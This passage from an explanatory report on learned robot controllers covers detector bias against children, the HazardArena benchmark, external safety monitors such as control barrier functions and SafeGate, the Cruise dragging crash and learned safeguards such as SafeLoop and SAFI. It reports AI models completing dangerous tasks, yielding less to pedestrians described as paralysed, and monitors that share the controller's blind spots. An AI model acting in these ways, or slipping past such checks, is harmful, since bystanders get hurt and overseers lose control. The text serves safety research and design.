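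People also react to everything the robot does. When it enters a corridor, visitors change course, and a minute later everyone is in a slightly different place than they would otherwise have been. A general impact penalty would include all these changes, so the robot would either avoid moving or, with a smaller β, have little incentive to avoid real harm. A measure based on irreversible change would assign a very small penalty to a bruise, because bruises heal.

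This research has not produced a method that a robot maker can adopt as is. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that the measures apply mainly to simple settings such as grids of squares, partly because using them requires observing the full state of the world. Recent work still starts from the same three baselines. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) compares them and picks the last, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes inaction as the usual reference point in this literature.

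Naming the people to protect is more practical. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested this on software agents that do one another favours, some of which damage an absent team's work. A penalty for harming that team cut the share of risky favours that did damage from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but it also reduced the share of requests the agents granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. Over half of the harm remained, even though the penalty named the team to protect. Software agents are a distant comparison for a robot, but the short-cut example involves the same trade-off.

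### People the cameras miss

A penalty for contact helps only if the controller detects the person. A trained detector is reliable on images similar to its training images, but training does little to constrain its output on other images. Similarly, a curve can pass exactly through measurements taken at one, two and three metres and be badly wrong at ten.

Distribution shift can come from small changes. In the 2025 study *LIBERO-Plus*, Senyu Fei and colleagues tested vision-language-action models on simulated tabletop tasks. Success rates fell from 95 per cent to below 30 per cent after modest changes in things like the camera angle or the arm's starting position. A cleaner who knocks the hospital robot's camera a few degrees to one side could cause such a shift. Amodei and colleagues warn that the resulting errors may come without warning, because nothing marks the network's command as a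 guess.

For bystanders, the best-studied result of uneven training is that detectors miss some people more than others. An early audit, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), found clearly worse performance on children. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, then tested eight widely studied detectors on street images. They had to label age and gender by hand, and found 591 children among 20,115 pedestrians, or about 3 per cent. These are some of the results:

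| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade RCNN | 5.1% | 26.6% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% |

Cascade RCNN missed the fewest adults, but it was five times as likely to miss a child as an adult. A developer who chose it for its overall score might never learn about this difference. At night the average miss rates rose to 38 per cent for adults and 63 per cent for children, though the figure for children is uncertain because the one dataset taken entirely at night contained only 68 children.

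The study found no significant overall difference by gender or skin tone. At night, however, the eight detectors missed 36.6 per cent of women and 33.2 per cent of men, and the gap was significant for six of them.

These are not collision rates, because a camera takes many pictures of the same child. Cascade RCNN would miss a child five times in a row only about once in 750 if the misses were independent, but they probably aren't, since the child is just as small and the light just as poor in the next picture. The researchers suggest that children are harder to detect than adults because they take up less of the image. If so, the gap may be smaller in a corridor, where a child two metres away fills much of the picture. But the study left out people who were mostly hidden, and in a hospital, beds and trolleys often hide people.

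Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested how hidden body parts and posture affect detection, using 194,909 pedestrians and eight detectors, including recent ones. The detectors were more likely to miss people who were seen from the side, had their legs together or had straight arms. Hiding the lower body impaired detection more than hiding the head or upper body. For the best detector, which missed 8 per cent of people at a medium setting, a hidden ankle raised the miss rate by about nine percentage points. The study didn't look at wheelchair users, but a patient in a wheelchair with a blanket over her legs has both ankles hidden.

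The confidence threshold is the score above which the software accepts that it has found a person. Raising it from zero to 0.75 increased the best detector's miss rate from 1 to 11 per cent, and another's from 7 to 61 per cent. An engineer who raises the threshold so that the robot stops less often for laundry bags therefore also makes it miss more people.

Newer detectors have narrowed some gaps. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) reports that the latest generation of one popular family improves most on small objects and crowded scenes, but it cites recent studies that still find children harder to detect than adults. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) attributes part of the problem to training data with too few children and disabled people. Adding more images of these groups should therefore help, and developers can check whether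 it does by measuring detection separately for each group.

Even a controller that detects a person may not give way. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models 3,157 written traffic scenes in which someone was about to cross, and changed only the description of that person. One small model, Qwen-3, chose to stop for about 70 per cent of people in the typical group but only 10 per cent of those described as paralysed. Other models chose to stop almost every time, though all of them did so less often for people described as paralysed. The word "paralysed" may have confused the models, since a paralysed pedestrian stepping off the kerb is an odd description.

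In a second test in the same study, the researchers showed pictures to models that can process images, and kept only the pictures for which the model answered that the pedestrian meant to cross and that the car had to stop. When asked separately whether the car should stop, the models answered yes in only 1 to 30 per cent of typical cases, depending on the model. The models were mostly small, and they were answering questions rather than driving. Still, the result shows that a correct answer about a person in a test doesn't guarantee the matching action.

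### The same movement in a different setting

Sometimes a controller detects everything and moves exactly as it should, and the result is still dangerous. For example, the movement that safely hands a baby a toy is dangerous if the object is a knife. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a test from pairs of tasks with matching objects, layouts and movements, which differ only in what makes one of them dangerous. For instance, the arm might push something into a harmless slot in one version and into a power socket in the other.

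The pairs help distinguish refusal from clumsiness. A robot that fails to put a fork in a socket may have refused or may just be clumsy, but clumsiness is less likely if it can do the harmless version. The researchers also recorded whether the robot approached the object, came close to completing the task, or finished it. On the socket task, one model came close to completion more often than another (62 against 46 per cent of attempts) but was clumsier and finished slightly less often (34 against 36 per cent), so counting only finished tasks would have made it look safer.

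The full set has 51 scenarios in seven categories, including fire, chemicals and harm to people. The main experiment used ten pairs in simulation. Chen and colleagues took four vision-language-action models that already had broad training and fine-tuned them on 1,000 demonstrations, all of harmless versions of the tasks. As the models got better at the harmless tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. By the end, the strongest model, π₀, completed 36 per cent of the harmless tasks and 33 per cent of the dangerous ones.

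The researchers then ran π₀ on a real robot arm, with a soft mannequin as the baby and safe substitutes for the other hazards. After training on harmless examples alone, and again after they added examples of refusing, the arm completed these shares of its trials:

| Task | Harmless version | Dangerous version | Dangerous version after refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand something to a baby | 89% | 82% | 0% |
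| Insert something into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 0% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 1% |
| Throw away valuables | 42% | 41% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 0.4% |

The refusal training worked well, and average performance on harmless tasks barely changed. But the refusal examples came from the same collection of scenarios as the test. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs of tasks that look and sound almost alike, such as handing things to a baby. The researchers conclude that the models had partly learned to recognise surface patterns. A hospital therefore can't assume that a robot trained to refuse tasks involving sockets and stoves will also refuse to hang a bag on a patient's drip line.

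They also tried a separate model as a judge that could block an action before the robot completed it. It caught every electrical and fire hazard but none of the cases involving valuables, and it wrongly flagged a third of the harmless fire scenarios. Since a model of this general kind can recognise a socket as dangerous, the researchers hypothesise that learning to move prevents such knowledge from affecting the robot's actions.

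An instruction can be dangerous even when the person giving it means no harm. A nurse might tell a robot to "take Mr Lee his water", not knowing that he is due for surgery in an hour and mustn't drink. The robot would make the same movements for a patient who could safely drink. HazardArena's dangers are visible in the picture or stated in the instruction, but this one is in the patient's record, which neither the nurse nor the robot has checked. Better recognition wouldn't help. The robot would need access to the record, or the hospital would have to exclude drinks from the robot's deliveries.

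*LIBERO-Plus* also found that the models tended to ignore the wording of their instructions. A robot may therefore make the same delivery whether or not a nurse adds "but only if he's awake".

### Behaviour that changes after the check

Retraining can change behaviour that the designer has already tested and accepted. If the company retrains the network to handle lift doors better, the robot may also behave differently in wards or around children, because the same parameters produce its behaviour in all these situations. Engineers can compare two versions of a written program line by line, but comparing two networks shows only that millions of parameters have changed slightly. Engineers can't tell from those changes whether the robot still stops for a crouching visitor.

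HazardArena provides evidence of such effects, although it had another purpose. Training on harmless tasks alone made the models complete more of the dangerous ones, which nobody had asked for or demonstrated. The refusal training also affected harmless tasks on the real arm. Average success barely changed, from 46.0 to 47.4 per cent, but success at discarding a cigarette safely rose from 37 to 55 per cent, while handing things over fell from 89 to 83 and dealing with valuables from 42 to 35. With about 100 trials for each figure, the two decreases could be due to chance, but the increase probably isn't.

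Gao and colleagues write that retrained parameters need validation before release, and they list whether a robot keeps its earlier abilities as one of the field's unsolved problems. The hospital therefore has to repeat the old tests after every update and compare the results case by case. Repeated tests still cover only what someone thought to test the first time, and detecting rare harms takes far more trials than most companies run.

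The people in the corridor also change their behaviour. In the first week, they keep a metre away from the robot. Six months later, porters overtake it within a hand's breadth because it has always given way. In 2018 the planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to make a similar prediction for roads. He argued that if pedestrians know driverless cars will always stop, they can step out without fear of being hit. His argument is theoretical, and pedestrians who have met a car that didn't stop may be more careful.

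A learned controller and the people around it can reinforce changes in each other's behaviour. Recordings from a hospital will mostly show people stepping aside for the robot, and will include few patients who can't. A network trained on those recordings may then drive closer to people, because in its data they usually moved. More people then step aside, which makes the pattern look even more reliable in the next set of recordings.

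### Written rules have most of these problems too

There is a good case for learned controllers because nobody can list everything that happens in a hospital corridor, and a network doesn't need the list. A rule that looks for two legs of a certain width might not recognise a patient shuffling past with a drip stand, a trailing dressing gown and a blanket over his head, but a network trained on a wide variety of people probably would. Li, Yin and colleagues credit vision-language-action models with adapting to new objects and places in ways that more specialised robots couldn't manage for decades.

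Written controllers have also injured people their authors forgot, as the missing rule for people away from crosswalks in Tempe shows. Amodei and colleagues themselves say that harmful results from a badly stated goal arise in almost any engineering discipline. Much of what makes a learned controller hard to predict is therefore not specific to learning:

| Problem | With written rules | What learning adds |
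|---|---|---|
| The designer leaves someone out | Common | No text in which a reviewer could notice the gap |
| The goal ignores bystanders | A route planner that minimises time does this too | Training actively finds behaviour that profits from the omission |
| Sensors miss people | A scanner at shin height misses footrests | Misses depend on age, posture and light in ways nobody chose |
| A harmless movement becomes dangerous | A factory arm will also put a part wherever its program says | People can ask in ordinary words for movements nobody has reviewed |
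| An update breaks something | Common | Any behaviour may change, and nobody can read the differences |
| People get used to the machine | The same | Retraining can build the new habits into the controller |

One weakness in the case for learning is that most of the evidence that these models cope with new situations comes from tasks they completed, such as picking up an unfamiliar cup. In HazardArena, the same ability to apply a skill to something new also took the arm from the harmless slot to the power socket. A designer can't keep the benefit of this ability and remove the danger just by choosing a more capable model.

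The designer can leave the protective stop to the second scanner and still use the network for what it may well do best, such as recognising the man under the blanket early and steering smoothly round him.

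## Limiting the learned controller from outside

Leaving the protective stop to a second scanner is one example of a general design. The network proposes each command, and a separate, much simpler device compares a few measurements with fixed limits and overrides any command that would violate a limit. The device fits in a page of code or a circuit diagram, so an engineer can check all of it, which nobody can do with the network.

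*Building Safer Robots* (Woodman, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) proposes a "Safety Protection System" for robots in people's homes, which blocks unsafe commands from the control software while the robot works. Its rules come from a hazard analysis, in which engineers sort hazards into four risk classes and write a safety requirement for every hazard in the two worst. Engineers first use these requirements to check the design, and the system later enforces them. The paper reports that when faults were introduced into the sensors and controllers of a simulated wheeled robot, the system consistently caught the controller faults. However, the researchers had anticipated those faults, and the system can enforce only the requirements that somebody wrote.

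### Caps on speed and force

The simplest external function is a speed cap, such as the 0.6 m/s limit near doorways. Ceiling markers could switch that limit on, so it doesn't depend on the network recognising a door.

A cap on motor current limits how hard the robot can push. Accelerating 60 kg at 1 m/s² takes 60 N, and friction adds a little, so the designer could limit the drive to 100 N. That is below the 130 N that the factory limits allow for sustained pressure on a lower leg. The cap doesn't limit the force of the initial impact, which depends on the robot's speed and mass, so the robot also has to stop in time.

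### How much distance a stop needs

A protective stop has to begin while the person is still far enough away. The person keeps walking while the robot reacts and brakes, and the robot keeps rolling. The separation distance S adds up these movements:

S = v_p × (t_r + t_b) + v_r × t_r + v_r² / 2a + C

Here v_p is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r the robot's speed, t_r its reaction time, t_b its braking time (v_r / a), a its braking deceleration, and C a margin for measurement errors. Designers of factory safety systems commonly assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. With a reaction time of 0.1 s, braking at 2 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, the hospital robot at top speed needs:

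- person's travel: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.6) = 1.12 m
- robot's travel before braking: 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.12 m
- robot's travel while braking: 1.2² / (2 × 2) = 0.36 m
- margin: 0.20 m

The total is 1.80 m, and the person's own walking accounts for more than half of it. A child running at 3 m/s raises the total to 2.78 m. If the robot takes 0.4 s to react, for example because it has to process a camera image, the total for a walking adult rises to 2.64 m. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 28 cm.

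A hospital corridor may be about 2.4 m wide. A robot that stops whenever someone comes within 1.80 m will therefore stop for nearly everyone who passes it, and at visiting time it will hardly move. Slowing down is more practical, because a slower robot needs less room:

| Robot's speed | Walking adult | Running child | Walking adult, 0.4 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m/s | 1.80 m | 2.78 m | 2.64 m |
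| 0.9 m/s | 1.37 m | 2.14 m | 2.12 m |
| 0.6 m/s | 0.99 m | 1.55 m | 1.65 m |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.65 m | 1.00 m | 1.22 m |

Suppose the robot is 60 cm wide and drives 10 cm from one wall. A visitor standing against the other wall takes up half a metre, which leaves a gap of 1.2 m, and the robot may pass at 0.77 m/s. If the robot drove down the middle instead, the gap would be 40 cm and it would have to slow almost to a stop. When the robot keeps to its wall, an oncoming bed a metre wide leaves a gap of 70 cm, which allows about 0.34 m/s. The choice of lane therefore affects delivery times as much as the brakes do.

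Doorways can require a lower speed than the 0.6 m/s limit suggested earlier, which allowed for a child walking at 1 m/s and included no margin. For an adult who walks out at 1.6 m/s and first comes into view 60 cm away, the formula gives 0.25 m/s. The designer can accept that speed, route the robot along the side with fewer doors, or decide that such encounters are rare enough to risk a gentle collision.

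The formula also doesn't cover everyone. A scanner that measures only distance can't tell a child from an adult, so the designer has to choose whether to assume running children everywhere, only on certain wards, or nowhere. S guarantees only that the robot has stopped by the time the person reaches it. A child who runs into a stopped robot at 3 m/s still gets hurt, and only padding can reduce the injury.

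### Switching to a simpler controller

Sometimes an emergency stop is too crude, and the robot needs another controller to take over. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed a design for this called Simplex. It combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple backup that engineers have verified, and a small decision module that chooses between them. Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight controls had a simpler backup based on those of the older 747.

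The module has to switch to the backup while the backup can still bring the machine to safety. On every cycle, it therefore checks whether the backup could still do so if the complex controller kept control for one more cycle and issued the worst possible command.

In the hospital robot example, suppose the backup controller brakes in a straight line and each cycle lasts 0.1 s. The robot is travelling at top speed, 75 cm from a parked bed. It needs 48 cm to react and stop, or 68 cm with the margin. After one more cycle it would be only 63 cm from the bed, so the module hands control to the backup now, and the robot stops 27 cm from the bed. The module's decision did not depend on why the network was driving that way, so nobody had to verify the network.

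The module also needs a rule for when to hand control back. If it did so as soon as the distance was sufficient again, the robot might lurch forward and brake several times a second. Waiting until the path has been clear for a second or two prevents this.

The backup is the weak point because it must be safe starting from any state in which the module might activate it. This is much harder to show for a machine among people than for a stationary bed.

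### Control barrier functions

A Simplex module makes an all-or-nothing choice, while a control barrier function does the same job continuously, changing the network's command only as much as safety requires. In the 2010s, Aaron Ames and colleagues worked out the form now in common use.

The designer first writes a function h of the machine's state x that is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the boundary and negative when it is unsafe. For the robot, h could be the distance to the nearest person minus 20 cm. The rule is that h may shrink, but no faster than in proportion to what is left of it:

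dh/dt ≥ −α × h(x)

The constant α sets how quickly the machine may use up its margin. At the boundary, h is zero, so the right-hand side is also zero and h can't fall further. A machine that starts safe and satisfies the inequality therefore stays safe.

To apply this to a command u, the designer needs a model of how commands change the state, usually dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. The inequality then becomes:

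∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α × h(x)

The gradient ∇h is the rate at which h changes with each state variable. On every cycle, a small program finds the command that satisfies the constraint and is closest to the network's command. If the network's command already satisfies the constraint, the program doesn't change it.

If a visitor is standing still straight ahead and the command is the robot's speed v, the distance d shrinks at v and the inequality reduces to v ≤ α(d − 0.2). With α at 1 per second, the speed limit is 1.8 m/s at a distance of 2 m, which is above the robot's top speed. The limit falls to 0.8 m/s at 1 m and 0.3 m/s at 0.5 m, and at 0.2 m the robot must stand still. The robot slows down smoothly instead of stopping abruptly, and the network still steers as long as the result satisfies the inequality.

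The guarantee depends on what the designer put into the model. With α at 1, keeping to the limit from top speed takes a deceleration of 1.2 m/s². With α at 2 it takes 2.4 m/s², which is more than these brakes can deliver, so the guarantee would not hold. The model must also include reaction time. If the visitor walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the limit with α at 1 becomes v ≤ (d − 0.2) − 1.6, which is negative once she is within 1.8 m. The robot would then have to back away, perhaps into someone behind it. The designer also has to decide what the robot does when no acceptable command exists.

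### Where the monitor gets its numbers

A proof about the inequality doesn't show that the numbers put into it are correct. If the distance d comes from the same camera network that missed the child, the program may measure to the wall behind her, find five metres of free corridor and approve full speed. She then gets hit even though the safeguard has worked as designed. An independent laser scanner avoids this failure, though it can still miss a footrest.

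Many hazards don't depend on distance, and a simple sensor for them may not exist. A laser scanner, for example, can't identify a syringe in the gripper. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a recent system that adds a barrier-function layer to a vision-language-action model. It points out that such layers need explicit constraints and exact measurements of whatever matters to safety, which are difficult to obtain when an arm handles objects seen through cameras.

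SafeGate shows where this leads. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, built it to check spoken or written commands before a robot acts on them. A language model lists the hazards of the command itself, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. The software matches each hazard to a template that people wrote in advance, with conditions for preventing it. Fixed rules then decide:

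1. If a severe hazard can't be prevented, reject the command.
2. If a hazard has no template, or critical information is missing, refer the command to a person.
3. Otherwise authorise it, and monitor the template's conditions while the robot works.

The rules are simple enough to check by hand, and Obi and colleagues report that, on 230 test commands, the gate accepted far fewer unsafe or defective ones than the systems they compared it with. It might well stop the glass of water from reaching the patient who is due for surgery, if the language model lists "may this patient drink?" as critical missing information. If the model doesn't list that question, the command goes through by default. Obi and colleagues object to hand-written constraints because they catch only what an engineer thought to check for, but their own gate depends in the same way on what the language model lists. That list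 may be longer, but nobody can inspect it beforehand.

### The car that pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then moved again as a safety measure, dragging her along the road. Cruise (2024) released the main account, a law firm's report with a partly redacted technical analysis by the consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from that report.

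The empty taxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the signal. She crossed the taxi's lane first, and during the 2.6 seconds she was in it, the taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph (9 to 22 km/h) because a learned component predicted that she would leave the lane in time. She did, but oncoming traffic then stopped her in the Nissan's lane, and the Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h).

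The taxi's software had calculated paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it considered only collisions with the taxi itself. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. She fell into the taxi's lane, 6.5 m ahead of it. The taxi began braking a quarter of a second before it struck her and had slowed by only half a mile per hour by then.

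Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact, just as the pedestrian landed in the lane, would have avoided contact. But it also concluded that the collision may not have been avoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before impact. By Exponent's own figure, the software would then have had about two seconds to react before it needed to brake. Exponent's finding that a careful human driver probably couldn't have stopped in time is easier to accept, since people need more than a second to react.

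What happened next matters most for the choice of a safe state:

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and the software registered a collision from the side |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stopped |
| 1.83 | It moved off to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spun, because her body was resisting the movement |
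| About 5 | Remote staff connected while the taxi was still moving |
| 5.8 | The software detected that one rear wheel was turning differently from the others and began to stop the taxi |
| 8.8 | The taxi came to rest, after dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |

Cruise's engineers had given the software two responses to a collision. After some collisions it made an emergency stop and stayed there, and after others, including this supposed side impact, it pulled over to the outermost lane. The software had the wrong position for the woman, so it chose the wrong response. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where pulling over would have required no movement, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on the map. Exponent found that the software's failure to classify her as a pedestrian made no difference at this point, because it treated every collision with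 something other than a vehicle the same way.

A camera on the left side had her legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The taxi stopped only because it compared wheel speeds, a check that doesn't require recognizing anything. Without that check, according to Koopman, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 m).

The taxi was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the recommended practice defining the term requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. He recommends that a vehicle should not move after a collision until the position of everyone nearby is known, including anyone who may be underneath. Exponent likewise writes that an alert driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

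A car standing in a traffic lane is a hazard, so there was a reason to pull over. Stranded Cruise cars had also blocked streets and got in the way of emergency crews, and Koopman suspects the resulting criticism influenced the design. But the remote staff connected within about five seconds, a short wait for a car that has already stopped. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging. The woman survived with severe injuries.

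Waiting would have worked only if the remote staff had responded well, and their recorded response was poor. They saw her flung onto the bonnet, but Koopman found no indication that anyone at Cruise called the emergency services. A bystander made the call. Cruise initially labelled the crash a minor collision.

Cruise's handling of the regulators did it more damage. By the time its staff met officials the next day, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. The staff played or tried to play the full video, but in most meetings they didn't mention the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it. The law firm found no proof of intent to mislead, though it didn't interview the regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

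On 7 November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). Cruise said the taxi would have stayed still with the update. The company later ceased operations, and NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025.

### When standing still does harm

Cruise's taxi should have stayed where it was, and it is tempting to conclude that the safe state is always a stop. The hospital robot has several situations in which it isn't:

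| Situation | What a plain stop does | What the designer can add |
|---|---|---|
| The robot has someone's foot against a wall | Keeps the foot trapped | A lever that releases the brakes, so that a nurse can push the robot away |
| It is in a doorway when a resuscitation team arrives | Blocks the team | The same lever, and a rule against waiting in doorways |
| A patient is holding on to it for support | Pulls the support from under her hand | Gentler braking when nothing is in front |
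| It has rolled onto the basement ramp | Lets it roll if the stop only cuts the motors | Brakes that springs close when the power fails |
| The arm is holding a tray of glass vials | Drops the tray if the gripper opens without power | A gripper that stays closed without power |

Most of these additions are mechanical, and none needs the network. Some of them conflict. A gripper that stays closed without power keeps a tray from falling, but it can also trap a patient's sleeve, so it needs a manual release.

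The robot should not try to free a trapped foot by itself, even by backing away. A nurse can see how the foot is lying, but the software would have to detect it, and Cruise's software got the position of an entire person wrong.

A stop also requires that the machine can stand without power. The hospital robot can, because it rests on its wheels. A two-legged robot stays upright only while its controller keeps correcting its balance, so cutting the power, the standard response in a factory, makes it fall. If a 60 kg humanoid 1.6 m tall topples like a rigid pole, the fall releases about 470 joules, eleven times the hospital robot's energy at top speed, and its head hits the ground at almost 7 m/s. The robot could land on anyone within about 1.6 m.

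The protective stop for a legged robot that falls without power has to keep the motors and the balance controller running. If that controller is learned, the stop depends on the kind of component it was supposed to override. The designer can have the robot kneel or sit down before the power goes off, but that takes time and assumes that the legs still work. Keeping people further away than the robot is tall requires none of this, so it is the better choice wherever possible.

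ISO is drafting a standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, meaning robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they have legs or balance on wheels. By June 2026 it had reached consultation on a committee draft, an early stage when much can still change. In ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, says that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part and that publication is planned for around May 2028.

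It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access, so it will not help with a hospital corridor. It also does not cover robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. A remotely steered humanoid performing for children would be outside its scope for both reasons.

### Safeguards that are themselves learned

Simple sensors miss many hazards, so researchers have begun to train safeguards too. Two 2026 projects report large improvements, one by having the robot retreat and the other by having it hold still.

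SafeLoop leaves the original vision-language-action model unchanged and adds two learned parts. The first, a risk predictor, takes the last three camera images, the joint positions and the model's next action. It estimates the probability of a "body" hazard, such as a collision or a jammed arm, and the time until it happens. It also makes the same two estimates for an "object" hazard, such as dropping something. About once a second, the second part, a small network, uses these four numbers to select whether to continue, save the current arm position as safe, or move the arm back to a saved position. After the arm moves back, the original model tries again. Many vision-language-action models pick their actions partly at random, so the second attempt may go better.

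Lou and colleagues tested it with three models on 24 simulated tasks, 16 times each. With one of the models, π₀, they also compared other responses:

| Method | Tasks completed | Runs with a body hazard | Runs with an object hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ alone | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| New attempt without moving back | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
| Fixed risk thresholds | 58.3% | 7.3% | 8.9% |
| SafeLoop | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

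Body hazards fell from 22.9 to 5.7 per cent of runs with another model, OpenVLA-OFT. Halting alone at each predicted hazard brought the completion rate close to zero, which explains the interest in retreating. Hazards fell by about 78 per cent on a real two-armed robot that folded cloth, stacked cups and put a toy in a drawer, 25 times each.

The fixed thresholds perform nearly as well as the learned decision-maker, so most of the benefit seems to come from the predictor and the retreat. This is useful to designers because thresholds are easier to read than a learned decision-maker.

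The other project, *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), began with a flaw in refusal training. In simulation, the team let an ordinary model start a forbidden task and then handed control to a version trained not to do it. Some of these versions never turned on a stove when they controlled the robot from the beginning, but nearly always did when they took over after the arm had started the task. Others left the task unfinished by dropping the bottle they were holding, which would count as a successful refusal in a test that counts only completed tasks.

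Their remedy, SAFI, uses recordings of the forbidden task but replaces the action at every moment with "keep the arm still and the gripper as it is". The network trains on these together with unaltered recordings of permitted tasks. The results after a takeover, averaged over three sets of tasks, were:

| Method | Forbidden task completed | Drops and similar incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.7% | 12.1% |
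| Training that pushes the model away from the forbidden actions | 12.2% | 16.3% |
| Refusal training (return to the home position) | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| SAFI | 1.3% | 0% |

Liu and colleagues report the effect on permitted tasks for two of the sets. Success fell only slightly, from 99.2 to 96.9 per cent on one and from 94.2 to 93.1 per cent on the other. When they left out the recordings of permitted tasks, success fell to zero because the robot had learned to hold still whatever it was asked to do.

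SAFI has been tested only in simulation, with one model and one training run. The researchers also included a task only if a scripted command to hold still prevented both completion and incidents. So on these tasks, a few lines of ordinary code would have produced the right movement, and the training adds the ability to recognize when to make it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that SAFI does not yet help where holding still is itself dangerous, as with the trapped foot.

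The percentages are impressive, but they are weaker evidence of safety than a speed cap or scanner would provide, because they cover only the situations tested. Lou and colleagues state that a "safe" position in their system has a low predicted risk but no formal guarantee.

These safeguards are also likely to fail at the same time as the controller. SafeLoop's predictor and the model it supervises both work from camera images, and in SAFI the safeguard and the controller are the same network. Poor light or a blanket over a patient's legs can cause both to fail at once. Retraining can change the safeguard as well as the controller, but it leaves a speed cap unchanged.

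The remaining error rates are high as well. With SafeLoop, OpenVLA-OFT still had a body hazard in about one run in 18. Designers of factory safety scanners commonly aim for less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The two figures measure different things, because the scanner target covers only faults in the scanner's own parts, and many of the hazards counted with SafeLoop would hurt nobody. But a fleet making 480 trips a day could not rely on a safeguard that lets a hazard through on one trip in 18.

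A decision once a second may be enough for an arm at a table, but the hospital robot travels 1.2 m in that time. Retreating would also be dangerous in a corridor, because someone may have stepped behind the robot. After a collision, retreating could repeat what happened in San Francisco.

The hospital could still use a learned safeguard for hazards that no scanner can measure, such as an arm about to knock over a drip stand. Its designer should allow the learned part to request a slower speed or a stop, but never to raise a cap or release a protective stop. A mistake by the learned part then usually causes only a delay, and the calculation for contact with people does not rely on it.

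## Testing when the harm is rare

A few dozen test runs will reveal a safeguard that lets a hazard through one time in 18. Harm rare enough for a hospital to accept is much harder to measure, because a test of ordinary length will probably contain none. A hospital might, for example, want fewer than one serious injury in 10 million encounters, counting an encounter each time a person comes within a few metres of a moving robot.

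If the chance of harm in one encounter is p, and the encounters are independent, the chance of n encounters without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). By the usual 95 per cent standard, the highest believable p is the one that would produce such a clean run only one time in 20:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

This upper bound falls below 1 in 10 million after 30 million clean encounters. The fleet makes 480 trips a day. If it meets about 20 people on each trip, it has roughly 10,000 encounters a day, so the test would take 3,000 days, or more than eight years. A clean week shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 23,000.

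A robot that is safer than the target could easily fail this test. At the rates assumed earlier, the fleet would cause one serious injury in about eight years, or one in 30 million encounters, which is a third of the target rate. It would have only a 37 per cent chance of getting through the 3,000 days without an injury. After one injury the bound rises to 4.7/n, so the test has to run for 13 years.

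### What resets the count

The formula assumes that every encounter tests the same machine in the same kind of use. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini as saying that the inference assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". If the manufacturer retrains the network every month, each version gets at most 300,000 encounters. A month without harm then gives a bound of 1 in 100,000, which is a hundred times too high.

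How much of the old count survives depends on the change:

| Change | Effect on the count |
|---|---|
| New language on the touchscreen | Continues, if the screen cannot affect movement |
| Retrained network | Restarts for everything the network controls, but the protective-stop circuit keeps its own record |
| Lower speed cap | Probably still a fair upper limit for collisions, though not for blocked doorways |
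| Same software on a ward with frailer patients | Restarts, because the earlier encounters involved different people |

The count can also go out of date without any update, because people change how they behave around a familiar robot.

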